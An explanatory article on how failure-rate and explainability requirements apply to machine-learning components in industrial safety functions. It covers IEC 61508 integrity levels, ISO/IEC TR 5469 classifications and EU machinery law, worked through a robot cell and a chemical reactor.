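# Explainability and probability-of-failure requirements for AI in safety-critical industrial settings

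## Why industrial safety asks for failure rates and reasons

*Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines the term as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of protective systems and other measures that reduce risk. Such systems include the pressure trip on a boiler and the interlock that keeps a guard door shut while a blade turns. People who build or approve this equipment want to know how often it will fail dangerously and why it acts as it does. Both questions are hard to answer when the equipment uses machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules an engineer wrote.

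Most of the field's vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, repeats the main definitions; its full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the equipment under control is the machine or plant. A safety function protects against a specific hazard by bringing this equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot cause harm, or keeping it there. A demand is an occasion when the safety function needs to work.

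Two imaginary installations illustrate these terms. The first is a robot cell, where an industrial arm moves heavy parts inside a marked area. A camera covers the area, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures classifies each new picture as containing a person or not. When a person enters, the system must stop the arm. The moving arm is the hazard, stopping it is the safety function, the stopped arm is the safe state, and each entry is a demand.

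The other installation is a chemical reactor, a cooled vessel in which a reaction gives off heat. A controller trained on plant data sets the coolant flow. If cooling falls behind, the mixture warms, the reaction speeds up and releases heat even faster, and the vessel may burst. In its guidance on control systems, HSE describes such reactions as particularly demanding because the loss of a single service can start a runaway. For instance, an agitator that loses its blades no longer carries heat to the cooled wall. HSE advises plants to measure the agitator's torque rather than its speed, because the shaft keeps turning at the normal speed without its blades.

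Cutting the power when in doubt is good advice for the cell, because the arm stops moving, but poor advice for the reactor, because it loses its cooling. IEC (2003), the since-superseded first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while the process is under continuous control. A reactor may need emergency cooling or an injection of a chemical that inhibits the reaction, and both need working pumps and full tanks.

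### Control and protection

Process plants separate the basic process control system, which handles everyday operation, from the protection system, which the process industry calls a safety instrumented system. HSE observes that designers normally build the control system for flexibility and maximum production, although its failure often leads to accidents. The protection system consists of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves. It takes the plant to its safe state only when a measurement passes a set limit. Engineers call this action a trip. HSE wants the protection system to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and its guidance also covers shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff. One fault in a shared part could disable both systems at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

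The camera in the robot cell is part of the protection system, so if its network overlooks a person, the arm keeps moving. The learned controller on the reactor is part of the control system, so a bad decision starts a dangerous sequence that a separate trip should stop. HSE counts control system failure as one of the events that set off an accident, and does not accept a claimed rate lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years of running. If a company needs a lower rate to show that its risk is tolerable, the controller becomes a safety-related system and the company must engineer it as one. Under this guidance, which still describes parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, anyone who uses a learning system for direct process control should treat the arrangement as novel and assess its risks accordingly.

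### Four levels of required reliability

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level corresponds to a band of permitted failure, and the standard expresses the bands in two measures. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces them:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
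|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, so SIL 1 begins at about the failure rate assumed for a human response. In the hourly column, SIL 1 begins at the best failure rate HSE accepts for an ordinary control system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the American scientific advisory body, gives traffic lights as a plausible example of SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single installation would average about 114,000 years between dangerous failures.

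Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits a safety function that is rarely needed. Under IEC 61508 and its process-industry offshoot, a function is low demand if it is called on no more than once a year. The reactor's emergency trip is one example. It may stand idle for years, during which a valve can seize without anyone noticing. HSE guidance on these systems explains that the probability of such a hidden fault grows until someone finds and repairs it, which is why engineers use an average probability.

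PFH suits safety functions that are needed often or continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, an extract from IEC material, gives the speed control of machinery and the burner control of furnaces as examples of continuous operation, where a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless another safeguard prevents it. Demands on the robot cell's safety function are separate events, but workers may enter the cell many times in a shift. If the function has a hidden failure, a worker will probably enter before a maintenance engineer finds it. Accidents would therefore happen almost as often as failures, which makes the hourly rate the natural measure.

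Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that, for functions with more than one demand a year, IEC 61511 permits either the probability of failure on demand (PFD) or the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) and offers no guidance on choosing between them. As demands become more frequent, the PFD needed to keep the accident rate constant falls, while the required PFH stays the same. The same function can therefore receive a different safety integrity level (SIL) depending on which measure its designers use.

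### Random and systematic failures

Both columns apply most easily to hardware that wears out. Nobody can predict exactly when a relay contact will weld shut or a camera sensor will burn out, but large numbers of similar parts fail at steady, predictable rates. Engineers call these random failures.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, data or software, and it recurs under the same conditions. Replacing the part with an identical one does not remove the fault, so the system has to be modified. For example, if the network in the robot cell never recognises a kneeling person, a new camera will not help. The IEC said in 2003 that systematic failures "cannot be statistically quantified", because the events leading to them are hard to predict.

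A program does not wear out, so IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. According to TR 5469, functional safety work concentrated on random hardware failures until programmable systems arrived, then shifted to mistakes made during design and development. Software still receives a SIL. For each level, the standard sets out methods and working practices for the whole life of the program, from specification to modification. A program is rated SIL 3 because its makers followed the rules for that level, not because anyone counted its failures.

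IEC's sentence about statistics is too strong if taken literally. The flaw stays the same, but the conditions that trigger it occur with some frequency. If one in five hundred entries to a cell is by a kneeling worker, a network that cannot detect kneeling people fails on at least one entry in five hundred. That failure rate is valid for that cell, with those workers and tasks. It would not apply if the camera were moved to a workshop where people kneel all day, even though the network would be unchanged. TR 5469 describes extending statistical reasoning to an AI's operating environment as relatively novel, and the success of this approach depends on knowing that environment well.

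### When the behaviour comes from data

Conventional safety software has been accepted without a measured failure rate because people can inspect it. If a reactor trips, an engineer can trace the output back to the line of code that compared a temperature with a limit, and then to the written requirement behind that line. Before the plant starts, an assessor can trace the requirement forward through the code to the output.

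A neural network breaks this chain at several points. TR 5469 separates a model's structure from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Engineers can check the structure and the code that executes it much as they check other software. But most of the knowledge that matters for safety is in the parameters. When an engineer chooses them by hand, as in a simple linear formula, they reflect what the engineer knows about the machine, and an assessor can review them. Training a large network adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce a measure of error, and an assessor who reads them won't find an entry for "person" or a rule about kneeling.

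The written specification is also missing, and the desired behaviour is instead implicit in the training examples. TR 5469 notes that this complicates the repair of known weaknesses. In ordinary safety software, designers usually keep the measures against different risks from interfering with one another so that they can test each one separately. If the owners of the robot cell add a thousand pictures of kneeling workers and retrain the network, the new pictures may correct that fault, but they may also disturb the network's response to people who are standing. An assessor cannot tell whether this has happened by examining the new pictures alone.

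Testers of AI systems also lose some of their usual shortcuts. With a conventional program, a tester can try values just on either side of a limit and have reasonable confidence about the values beyond. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from the IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, finds this technique hard to transfer to AI because an AI system has so many possible states, and such complex ones. The National Academies note that any two camera pictures are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard even to define which pictures the training data cover. Engineers also cannot find gaps in that coverage by inspecting the network's internals.

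These objections are weaker for small models. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) recommends models simple enough for people to interpret, because an engineer can then remove inputs that have no causal effect on the result. However, these simpler models are often less likely to give a correct answer. TR 5469 also warns that decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable, quickly become too complex for anyone to understand in real applications.

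### What counts as an explanation

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, distinguishes explainability from transparency, and TR 5469 adopts its definitions. Explainability is an AI system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that people can understand. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system's internal processes is available to stakeholders. Engineers often use "transparency" more loosely, for anything that makes an AI system less of a black box.

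A supplier could be highly transparent, handing over the training code and every parameter of the camera network, without telling the owner of the cell why the arm failed to stop. Conversely, TR 5469 notes that a desirable level of explainability is often achievable without much transparency, and that too much internal detail can confuse readers or conflict with confidentiality and security. Explainability is usually more useful to a safety assessor than transparency, provided the factors given in the explanation really produced the result, which the definition of explainability does not guarantee.

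### Why ask for both

Either requirement would be enough if engineers could meet it perfectly. Assessors could judge the risk from a failure rate known to hold in every condition of use, even without knowing how the model works. With a complete explanation, they could treat the model much like conventional software, which TR 5469 accepts in principle for behaviour that has become completely explainable to humans. Engineers cannot meet either requirement perfectly for a large network today, and the two kinds of evidence have different gaps.

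Industrial safety requires a failure rate because risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The National Academies describe safety as achieved when this risk is below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out together and which varies by setting. Without a failure rate for the robot cell's camera, nobody can tell whether the cell meets that level, or how much a second sensor would have to contribute. The usual machine-learning accuracy scores do not provide this figure. The National Academies roughly illustrate how far a good score is from establishing safety by contrasting a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, an older test of image classification, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is inexact because an error per picture and a dangerous failure per hour are different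 quantities, and many misclassified pictures would injure no one.

Even a sound failure rate is an average over the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose the network misses one entry in a thousand. The misses could be spread across all workers, giving each a small risk, or they could all involve one worker whose clothing matches the floor. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, that worker may have no protection at all.

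An explanation can expose a fault of this kind before anyone is hurt. Suppose everyone in the training and test pictures wore an orange vest. The network passes its tests but may miss a visitor in a dark coat. If an explanation had shown that the network responds to orange cloth, the engineers would have known of this risk without having to test for it. If it had shown a response to heads and limbs, with or without vests, they would have had some reason to expect that the coat makes no difference. Similarly, two controllers for the reactor may have identical records until a batch heats early, even though one raises the coolant flow because the temperature is climbing and the other because forty minutes have passed, which is when earlier batches always warmed up.

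Knowing the reasons for an AI system's behaviour is useful in safety work mainly because it gives grounds for believing that the system will also behave correctly in situations nobody has tested. The reasons can also help investigators after an accident, if the plant recorded the camera pictures or sensor readings at the time.

Explaining a system's decisions does not show how often it fails, however. A network that responds to heads and limbs may still miss one person in fifty, and an explanation of its output will not reveal a worn relay downstream. TR 5469 also cautions that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. It asks assessors to consider whether the explanation is correct, reproducible and intelligible to its recipient, who might be a developer or a member of an emergency crew. The two requirements can also conflict, because a more explainable model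 sometimes makes poorer decisions. An owner who replaces the camera network with a simpler one that is easier to understand but misses more people needs the failure rates of both to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

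## Placing the AI in the safety standards and the law

The rules that apply to a learned model depend mostly on what it does in the installation. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies an AI by its influence on a safety function and, separately, by whether known methods can assure its safety properties. The IEC has included the second classification in the forthcoming edition of IEC 61508. EU machinery law classifies AI differently, so the designer of the robot cell has to classify the same camera under several schemes.

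### Six usage levels

TR 5469 calls the grade for influence the usage level. The right-hand column applies each level to the robot cell or the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The camera network decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model reports that the camera lens is getting dirty |
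| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the logic that stops the arm |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller changes how often the reactor needs its trip |
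| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and behaviour control | A model counts finished parts from a copy of the camera pictures |

The camera network is at Level A1 because its output alone determines whether the arm stops. The importance of an A2 model depends on its role. For example, a model that checks for a dirty lens matters far more if nothing else would detect that the camera's view is obscured.

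The reactor's controller is at Level C. TR 5469's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. When the controller cools the vessel badly, the trip has to act more often, and a stuck valve would matter each time. If the risk assessment relies on the controller having a lower failure rate than HSE accepts for an ordinary control system, the controller becomes a safety-related system and moves to Level A1.

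Footnotes to the classification table allow models at levels A1 to C to learn only offline, during development. Only a Level D model may keep learning in use. A controller that retunes itself after every batch therefore does not fit Level C, even if a good safety trip backs it up. Under a later, milder clause of TR 5469, a system that learns in use needs only very careful consideration before it is used at levels A to C. The stricter rule in the footnotes helps assessors because the model they test will not change afterward.

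### Three technology classes

The technology class depends on the methods available to developers and assessors. They can develop and review a Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers technologies for which the standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

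A single component often contains parts that belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software, which an assessor can review under IEC 61508, so TR 5469 places them in Class I. The trained network that runs on them more likely belongs to Class II or III. When a supplier offers a certified neural network library, the harder task of assuring the trained network remains.

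The class also depends on where the model's parameters come from. Engineers can treat the reactor's controller as Class I if it is a linear formula whose five coefficients they chose by hand, or fitted to plant data and then each checked against the known heat balance.

Clause 7 of TR 5469 describes how developers can build a safety case when the existing standards fall short. They divide the AI's work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it and producing outputs. For each stage, they state the properties they want, work out detailed methods for achieving them, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. In the robot cell, the data might need to cover the postures workers adopt, and the criterion might be a minimum number of pictures of each posture under each kind of lighting. At the output stage, the criterion might be a limit on the network's estimated uncertainty, above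 which the arm stops. Developers then need an overall argument connecting these criteria to an accepted principle for judging risk, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable. This connection is the hardest to make, because having enough pictures doesn't establish how likely the arm is to injure someone.

The two grades combine as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
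|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts plus extra requirements suited to the level | No adequate set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A technical report cannot ban anything, but in practice the Class III entry means that manufacturers and assessors have no accepted list of evidence for a Class III model. The entry explicitly applies as of the date of publication, so a new assurance method could move a technology from Class III to Class II even if the technology has not changed.

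Level D is available to every class because the safety argument does not rely on the AI working correctly. Assessors instead examine the barrier between the AI and the safety function, which they can do with existing standards. TR 5469 mentions a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that confines a program so that it cannot interfere with others on the same computer.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators better understand their situation. The paper says that Level D lets engineers put AI into service with existing risk-reduction measures, and it describes the freedom to update the model online as an advantage. This reasoning holds if the prediction is merely helpful, but Level D no longer fits if the plant relies on operators to close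 a valve because of what the model shows them, since the prediction then influences a protective action.

### Changing the level by changing the design

Suppose the owner of the robot cell adds a conventionally built and certified laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything crosses the boundary. The camera now only sounds a warning when someone approaches. The network is unchanged, but it moves from Level A1 to Level C. Stopping the arm no longer depends on the network, but the network still affects the demand rate on the scanner, because people who hear the warning may turn back before they reach the boundary. If the owner removes the warning and uses the camera only to count parts, over a link that carries nothing back to the robot's controls, the network moves to Level D.

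The new design reduces production somewhat, because the scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet and stops the arm for both. To avoid these stops, an owner may let the camera mute the scanner whenever the network detects only a pallet. That returns the network to Level A1, because a worker whom it misclassifies as a pallet would have no protection from the moving arm.

A Class III network has the same problem at Level C as at Level A1, because the table lists no known methods for it at either level. This looks stricter than ordinary plant practice, since process plants have long run controllers of modest reliability behind a separate trip. Level C in TR 5469 even includes techniques whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, but the table makes no exception for them. If the reactor's controller is a Class III network, its owner can replace it with a model simple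 enough for Class I or II, or try to have the network's use classified as Level D.

Level D requires more than the existing trip, because a controller that can push the reactor towards its limit still affects how often the trip must act. Engineers can put fixed logic between the controller and the coolant valve to keep every command within a range they have shown to be harmless. This also gives the controller less freedom to improve the process, which it was installed to do.

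Neither installation needs a classification if its designers can remove the hazard, for example by using an arm too light and slow to hurt anyone. The IEC 61508 series ranks inherently safe design above guards and protective devices. TR 5469 covers AI only in protective devices and their development.

### Whether the classes measure the right thing

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the IFA criticised a draft of the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 article published by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. They objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. They also objected that a technology's particular features "play no role whatsoever" in its class, which depends solely on compliance with functional safety standards, even though the report was written because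 those standards do not address AI.

The objection about risk still applies to the published text. A network that stops a light sorting arm and one that stops a press capable of killing someone are both at Level A1. The table does not include severity, exposure or SIL, so the classification alone cannot show which of two A1 applications needs more evidence. Risk is considered later, when developers derive the extra requirements for Class II partly from the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, which grade safety functions by SIL.

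Steimers and Bömer's complaint about the technology's features is now only partly right. The published definition of the classes refers to how far a technology satisfies an identified set of properties, and a note describes the factors in clause 8 as highly relevant to the classification. These include the degree of automation, explainability, the complexity of the environment and the maturity of the technology. Steimers and Bömer had suggested clause 8 as a better tool for assessing the classes. But TR 5469 gives no rule for deriving a class from these factors, so two assessors could agree that a network is barely explainable and works in a complex environment, and still disagree on whether it belongs to Class II or Class III.

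The circularity they pointed out also remains, and it matters more once a standard uses the classes to define its own scope.

### IEC 61508 from 2010 to the third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. The software architecture table in Part 3 lists the technique "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a "not recommended" mark from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use a technique marked this way if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry concerns programs that predict and correct faults during operation, which Part 7 explains in terms of rules derived from a specification. This description fits older rule-based expert systems better than a neural network trained on camera images, so reading the entry as a general ban on AI above SIL 1 goes too far. According to TR 5469, however, some other standards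 explicitly forbid AI.

Steimers and Bömer found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and reported that the revision then under way made no provision for it. In February 2025, however, IEC circulated for voting a draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), whose scope clause used TR 5469's technology classes. The draft applied the standard to Class I software algorithms, and to Class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The clause did not mention Class III. The corresponding draft of Part 3, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, has a garbled sentence that names both Classes II and III but does not make clear whether the software requirements apply to them.

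If the new edition of IEC 61508 defines the classes as TR 5469 does, its scope is circular, because it applies to Class I software, which is defined as software that developers can handle with standards such as IEC 61508. That definition doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether a network belongs to Class I.

A note in the 2025 draft allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. A processor rated SIL 3 could therefore run a network for which nobody can justify any SIL. The rating would cover faults in the processor and would not show that the network recognises people.

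IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval on 1 June 2026, and the final vote on the edition closed on 13 November. In mid-November the project record, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still listed Part 1 as in development and gave no result for the vote. The 2010 edition therefore remains the one to use. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a group that nominates members to the British committee, forecasts the new edition for early 2027. The page dates the voting draft about a year later than IEC's documents do, so its forecast deserves some caution.

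IEC's summary of the final Part 1 confirms that the scope includes a clarification on AI by software technology class. According to the summary, the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to external guidance. The two hazard-analysis clauses it cites concern human factors and security, so only the external guidance appears to apply to AI. IEC has also added definitions of the three software technology classes to Part 4. The 2025 draft is good evidence of how the committee meant to treat Class II, but the summaries do not reproduce the final clause, whose wording may differ.

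The list of changes to Part 3, the software part, does not mention AI. It includes a separate annex on "data driven systems", which in IEC 61508 means software whose behaviour engineers configure through data, such as a table of limits, rather than machine learning. According to IEC, the other changes include requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a modification. This would be useful after retraining a neural network, but would not replace a method of assuring one.

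### The unfinished specification for Class II

Developers of Class II systems will therefore depend heavily on TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. All three deal with AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. DIN describes Part 1 as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards, so a manufacturer could not use it alone. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and has particular detail on machine learning.

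*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, gives an informal impression of the work before a meeting in Sydney. Its writer worries about people who "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves well, and says the group is moving towards bringing functional safety management to AI developers, with managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid. These demands are sensible for the robot cell, where an accident involving a retrained network would be impossible to investigate without a version record, but they do not provide a failure rate.

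The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October the paper on hydrogen dispersion still described the specification as a committee draft, a stage at which experts can make substantial changes. If IEC publishes its third edition in early 2027 with the Class II clause intact, the new standard may refer developers to a specification that is not yet final.

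Machinery makers have one published document specifically on machine learning, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO/IEC, 2021). It explains how to include the hazards of machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, provided that the AI acts within specified limits. It excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors, so it covers a model that plans a robot's normal movements but not an AI-based camera that stops the robot.

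### EU machinery law

Unlike these documents, the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I lists products whose safety a manufacturer may not certify alone. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such a system built in, but only in respect of that system.

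Manufacturers of products in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body can examine a type, verify an individual unit, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality assurance system. Manufacturers of most other machinery may assess it themselves.

The regulation's wording leaves some doubt about whether the robot cell needs third-party assessment. Engineers trained its network before delivery and then froze the parameters, so in one sense its behaviour does not evolve. On a narrow reading, only systems that continue to learn in use would need assessment. That would be odd, because the requirement would cover systems that TR 5469's table excludes from Level A1 but not the frozen networks that manufacturers are more likely to install. On a broader reading, "self-evolving" covers any behaviour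 acquired through machine learning, and the words "partially" and "using machine learning approaches" give this reading some support. A manufacturer who wrongly adopts the narrow reading will have sold machines without the required assessment, so it is safer to consult a notified body early.

The regulation also prohibits the control system of self-evolving machinery from making it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that people be able to correct the machinery at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

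The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally added a second set of requirements. The Act treats an AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. Machinery was among these products, so the maker of a learned safety camera faced two overlapping regulations. The Digital Omnibus on AI moves the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Commission adopts under powers in the main law. Until such an act applies, machinery makers have to work from the Machinery Regulation's own clauses on self-evolving systems. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites the Omnibus from the Official Journal of July.

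The reactor's agitator is machinery, but EU law on pressure equipment governs the vessel and the devices that protect it from excess pressure. Pressure equipment was also on the AI Act's list in 2024, and the new route for machinery does not cover it. A learned model that replaced the emergency trip could therefore come under the AI Act directly.

The learned controller is harder to place because the AI Act, as adopted, counts any component whose failure endangers people or property as a safety component, even if it performs no safety function. An engineer who has classified the controller at Level C therefore cannot assume that it is also outside the safety system under the law.

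### Failure rates and explanations in each text

| Text | Does it bind? | Failure rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, it only informs | None required | None required, though it advises an evaluation of explainability |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Only through a contract, a regulator or another law | Required for each safety function | None required |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Not yet published | Required in the 2025 draft | None among the listed changes |
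| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Not yet published | Open until the text is final | Open until the text is final |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | No figure | Planned actions, for operators |
| AI Act | Yes, but for machinery the Omnibus diverts its requirements | Thresholds that the provider chooses | Enough information to interpret the output |
| Digital Omnibus | Yes, with the details for machinery left to a delegated act | No figure of its own | None of its own |

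Only IEC 61508 sets numerical limits, and its 2025 draft still lets a manufacturer claim the target failure rate for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements, without measuring the rate. Long industrial experience gives this practice some support for conventional software. If TS 22440 extends it to Class II models, a certificate could imply that a network has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, even though nobody has tested it to anything near that rate.

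Under the Machinery Regulation, a fault or logic error in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Taken literally, this allows no dangerous failures, but in practice technical standards supply the numerical limits. Two standards for safety-related control systems in machinery, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, set bands of dangerous failures per hour. When the EU recognises a standard as harmonised, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers, so the law can accept a failure rate without specifying one itself.

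The regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation in a clause on ergonomics. Where relevant, self-evolving machinery has to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This helps someone standing beside the robot, but an assessor who wants to know why the network failed to detect a kneeling worker needs a different kind of explanation. The regulation helps the assessor more by requiring such machinery to allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded. The data must be kept for a year, and national authorities can request them to check conformity.

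The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not to safety components in machinery. If the delegated act carries over the rule on thresholds, the maker of the camera will have to choose a maximum error rate for the network and show how this limit relates to the rate of dangerous failures.

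## Turning a tolerable accident rate into a limit on model errors

The designers of the robot cell need to know how often its camera can be allowed to miss a person. They start from the tolerable yearly risk of death for a worker and divide it among the hazards of the job. The moving arm's share limits how often the safety function that stops the arm may fail, and the designers allocate part of that limit to the model.

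### Where tolerable frequencies come from

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that companies widely use the HSE document to set their own boundaries. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally set the highest tolerable risk of death at 10⁻³ per year (one in a thousand) for a worker and 10⁻⁴ for a member of the public. They set the broadly acceptable level at 10⁻⁶ for both.

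HSE first used the limit for workers in 1992, because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. Risktec considers the limit quite lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical plants.

Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major-hazard sites, frames this duty as two questions: what more could the operator do, and why has it not done so? An operator may reject a sensible measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that the cost could be up to ten times the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate.

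HSE expects an owner's controls to match authoritative good practice, such as recognised standards, however low the calculated risk. If good practice calls for a guard, the guard must be in place even if people use the machine only briefly. HSE also assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, often the one most exposed, so an employer cannot make a dangerous job look safe by regularly replacing the people who do it. The calculation for the robot cell should therefore assume that one worker makes every entry.

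### From a worker's risk to a missed entry

In the following calculation, only the first figure comes from HSE. The others are assumptions or follow from them.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 10⁻³ per year |
| The company's own target for all hazards of the job | 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Share for the robot arm, one fifth | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| The same risk spread over 2,000 working hours | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
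| Permitted missed entries, if one in a hundred is fatal | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Permitted share of missed entries, at ten entries an hour | 10⁻⁷ |

The system may therefore miss at most one entry in ten million. The least certain assumption is that one missed entry in a hundred is fatal, a fraction that depends on the arm's speed and on whether the worker has room to step away. If one in ten were fatal, the limit would be one in a hundred million. Machinery designers often skip this calculation and use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, which derive the required safety level from the severity of injury, exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding harm. The limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour calls for SIL 2.

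The last step treats each missed entry as a separate dangerous failure. This suits a model error, which ends when the worker leaves, but not a welded relay, which would leave every entry unprotected until someone replaced it. The resulting limit of 10⁻⁷ per entry is easy to misread as a SIL 4 requirement, because it is a hundred times stricter than the lower edge of the SIL 4 band for probability of failure on demand. The function needs only SIL 2 by the hourly measure, and the per-entry limit is so strict because people enter so often. If a locked gate reduced the entries to one an hour, the camera could miss one in a million.

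The limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour covers the whole safety function, including the lens, the computer and the relay that cuts the power. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an AI's statistical errors should count toward the budget that a SIL allows for random dangerous failures. Existing standards set no numerical target for software alone. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes deriving a target for a component built from data by using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the hardware in the cell needs half the budget, the network may miss only one entry in twenty million.

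### From entries to camera frames

The network classifies individual frames, while the limit applies to whole entries. Suppose the arm stops as soon as the network detects a person in any of the first five frames after someone crosses the boundary. The system then misses an entry only if the network misses the person in all five frames. Suppose also that the network misses 1 per cent of frames that contain a person. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a thousandth of the 10⁻⁷ limit.

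In reality, the five frames are very similar because they span only about a fifth of a second at 25 frames a second, and the worker's clothes, posture and lighting barely change in that time. A network that misses the first frame because the worker is kneeling will probably miss the next four as well. Even if only 1 per cent of first-frame misses persist through all five frames, the chance of missing the entry is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times the limit. At ten entries an hour, the system would overlook someone about twice in a working year.

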